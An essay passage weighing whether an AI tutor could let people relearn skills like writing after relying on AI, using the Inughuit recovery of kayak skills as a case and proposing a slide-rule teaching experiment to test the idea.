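An AI's greatest advantage over human teachers is that it can teach everybody at once. Suppose a country has only 1,000 good writers left, and each can train five others every five years, who then teach as well. There would be 6,000 good writers after five years, 36,000 after ten, 216,000 after fifteen and about 1.3 million after twenty. An AI that taught equally well could train 1.3 million people in the first five years, if they were willing to learn.

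An optimist can make a strong case from this. Almost every skill that AI might replace is one that adults can learn, and an aligned AI would be a patient teacher available to anyone at any hour. A few years with 16 migrants seem to have been enough for about a hundred Inughuit to recover skills they had lacked for decades. If recovery is that quick, a daughter whose generation does not learn to write could still choose to learn at thirty, and so could her children. Meanwhile, most children could spend the hours they would have spent learning to write on something else. The optimist could add that even a total loss would not be final, because the Soviet physicists managed with much less help than an AI could give.

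The case for the opposite conclusion is that the Inughuit knew something was missing, because they were hungry and could not catch the fish in their streams. The daughter's generation would have excellent letters, so they would notice the loss only if somebody tested them without AI. They would then have to want the skill enough to practise for years while a machine did the work well, which is the reason Stuart Russell expects people to stop learning. They would also have to trust the AI's lessons, because a beginner who knows no good writers cannot tell whether it is teaching her well. If it taught a whole generation slightly badly, nobody would know enough to object.

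People would most likely want the skill back because they had lost the AI, and then they would have lost their teacher too. Keeping copies of the teaching AI on many separate computers would help, but not in a long power cut. Printed textbooks would survive that, as would the skills a minority of people still had. The 1,000 writers in the example would then be very valuable, even though they would take twenty years to do what the AI could have done in five.

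The optimist has the stronger case about individuals but not about whole societies. An adult who wants to write can probably learn, and a good AI would make it easier. But nothing in these cases suggests that millions of people would take up a skill they had never had while a machine was doing the job well. The Inughuit went back to kayaks because kayaks brought in food they could not get any other way.

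Researchers could test part of this now. Hardly anyone under sixty can use a slide rule, but some retired engineers still can. A few hundred young volunteers could try to learn it from an AI alone while others learned from the engineers, who would then judge both groups without knowing who had taught whom. The test has to happen while there are still engineers to judge it. The number of volunteers who dropped out would be as informative as the scores. Failure would be a serious warning, but success would not prove much about writing, which is much harder to learn.
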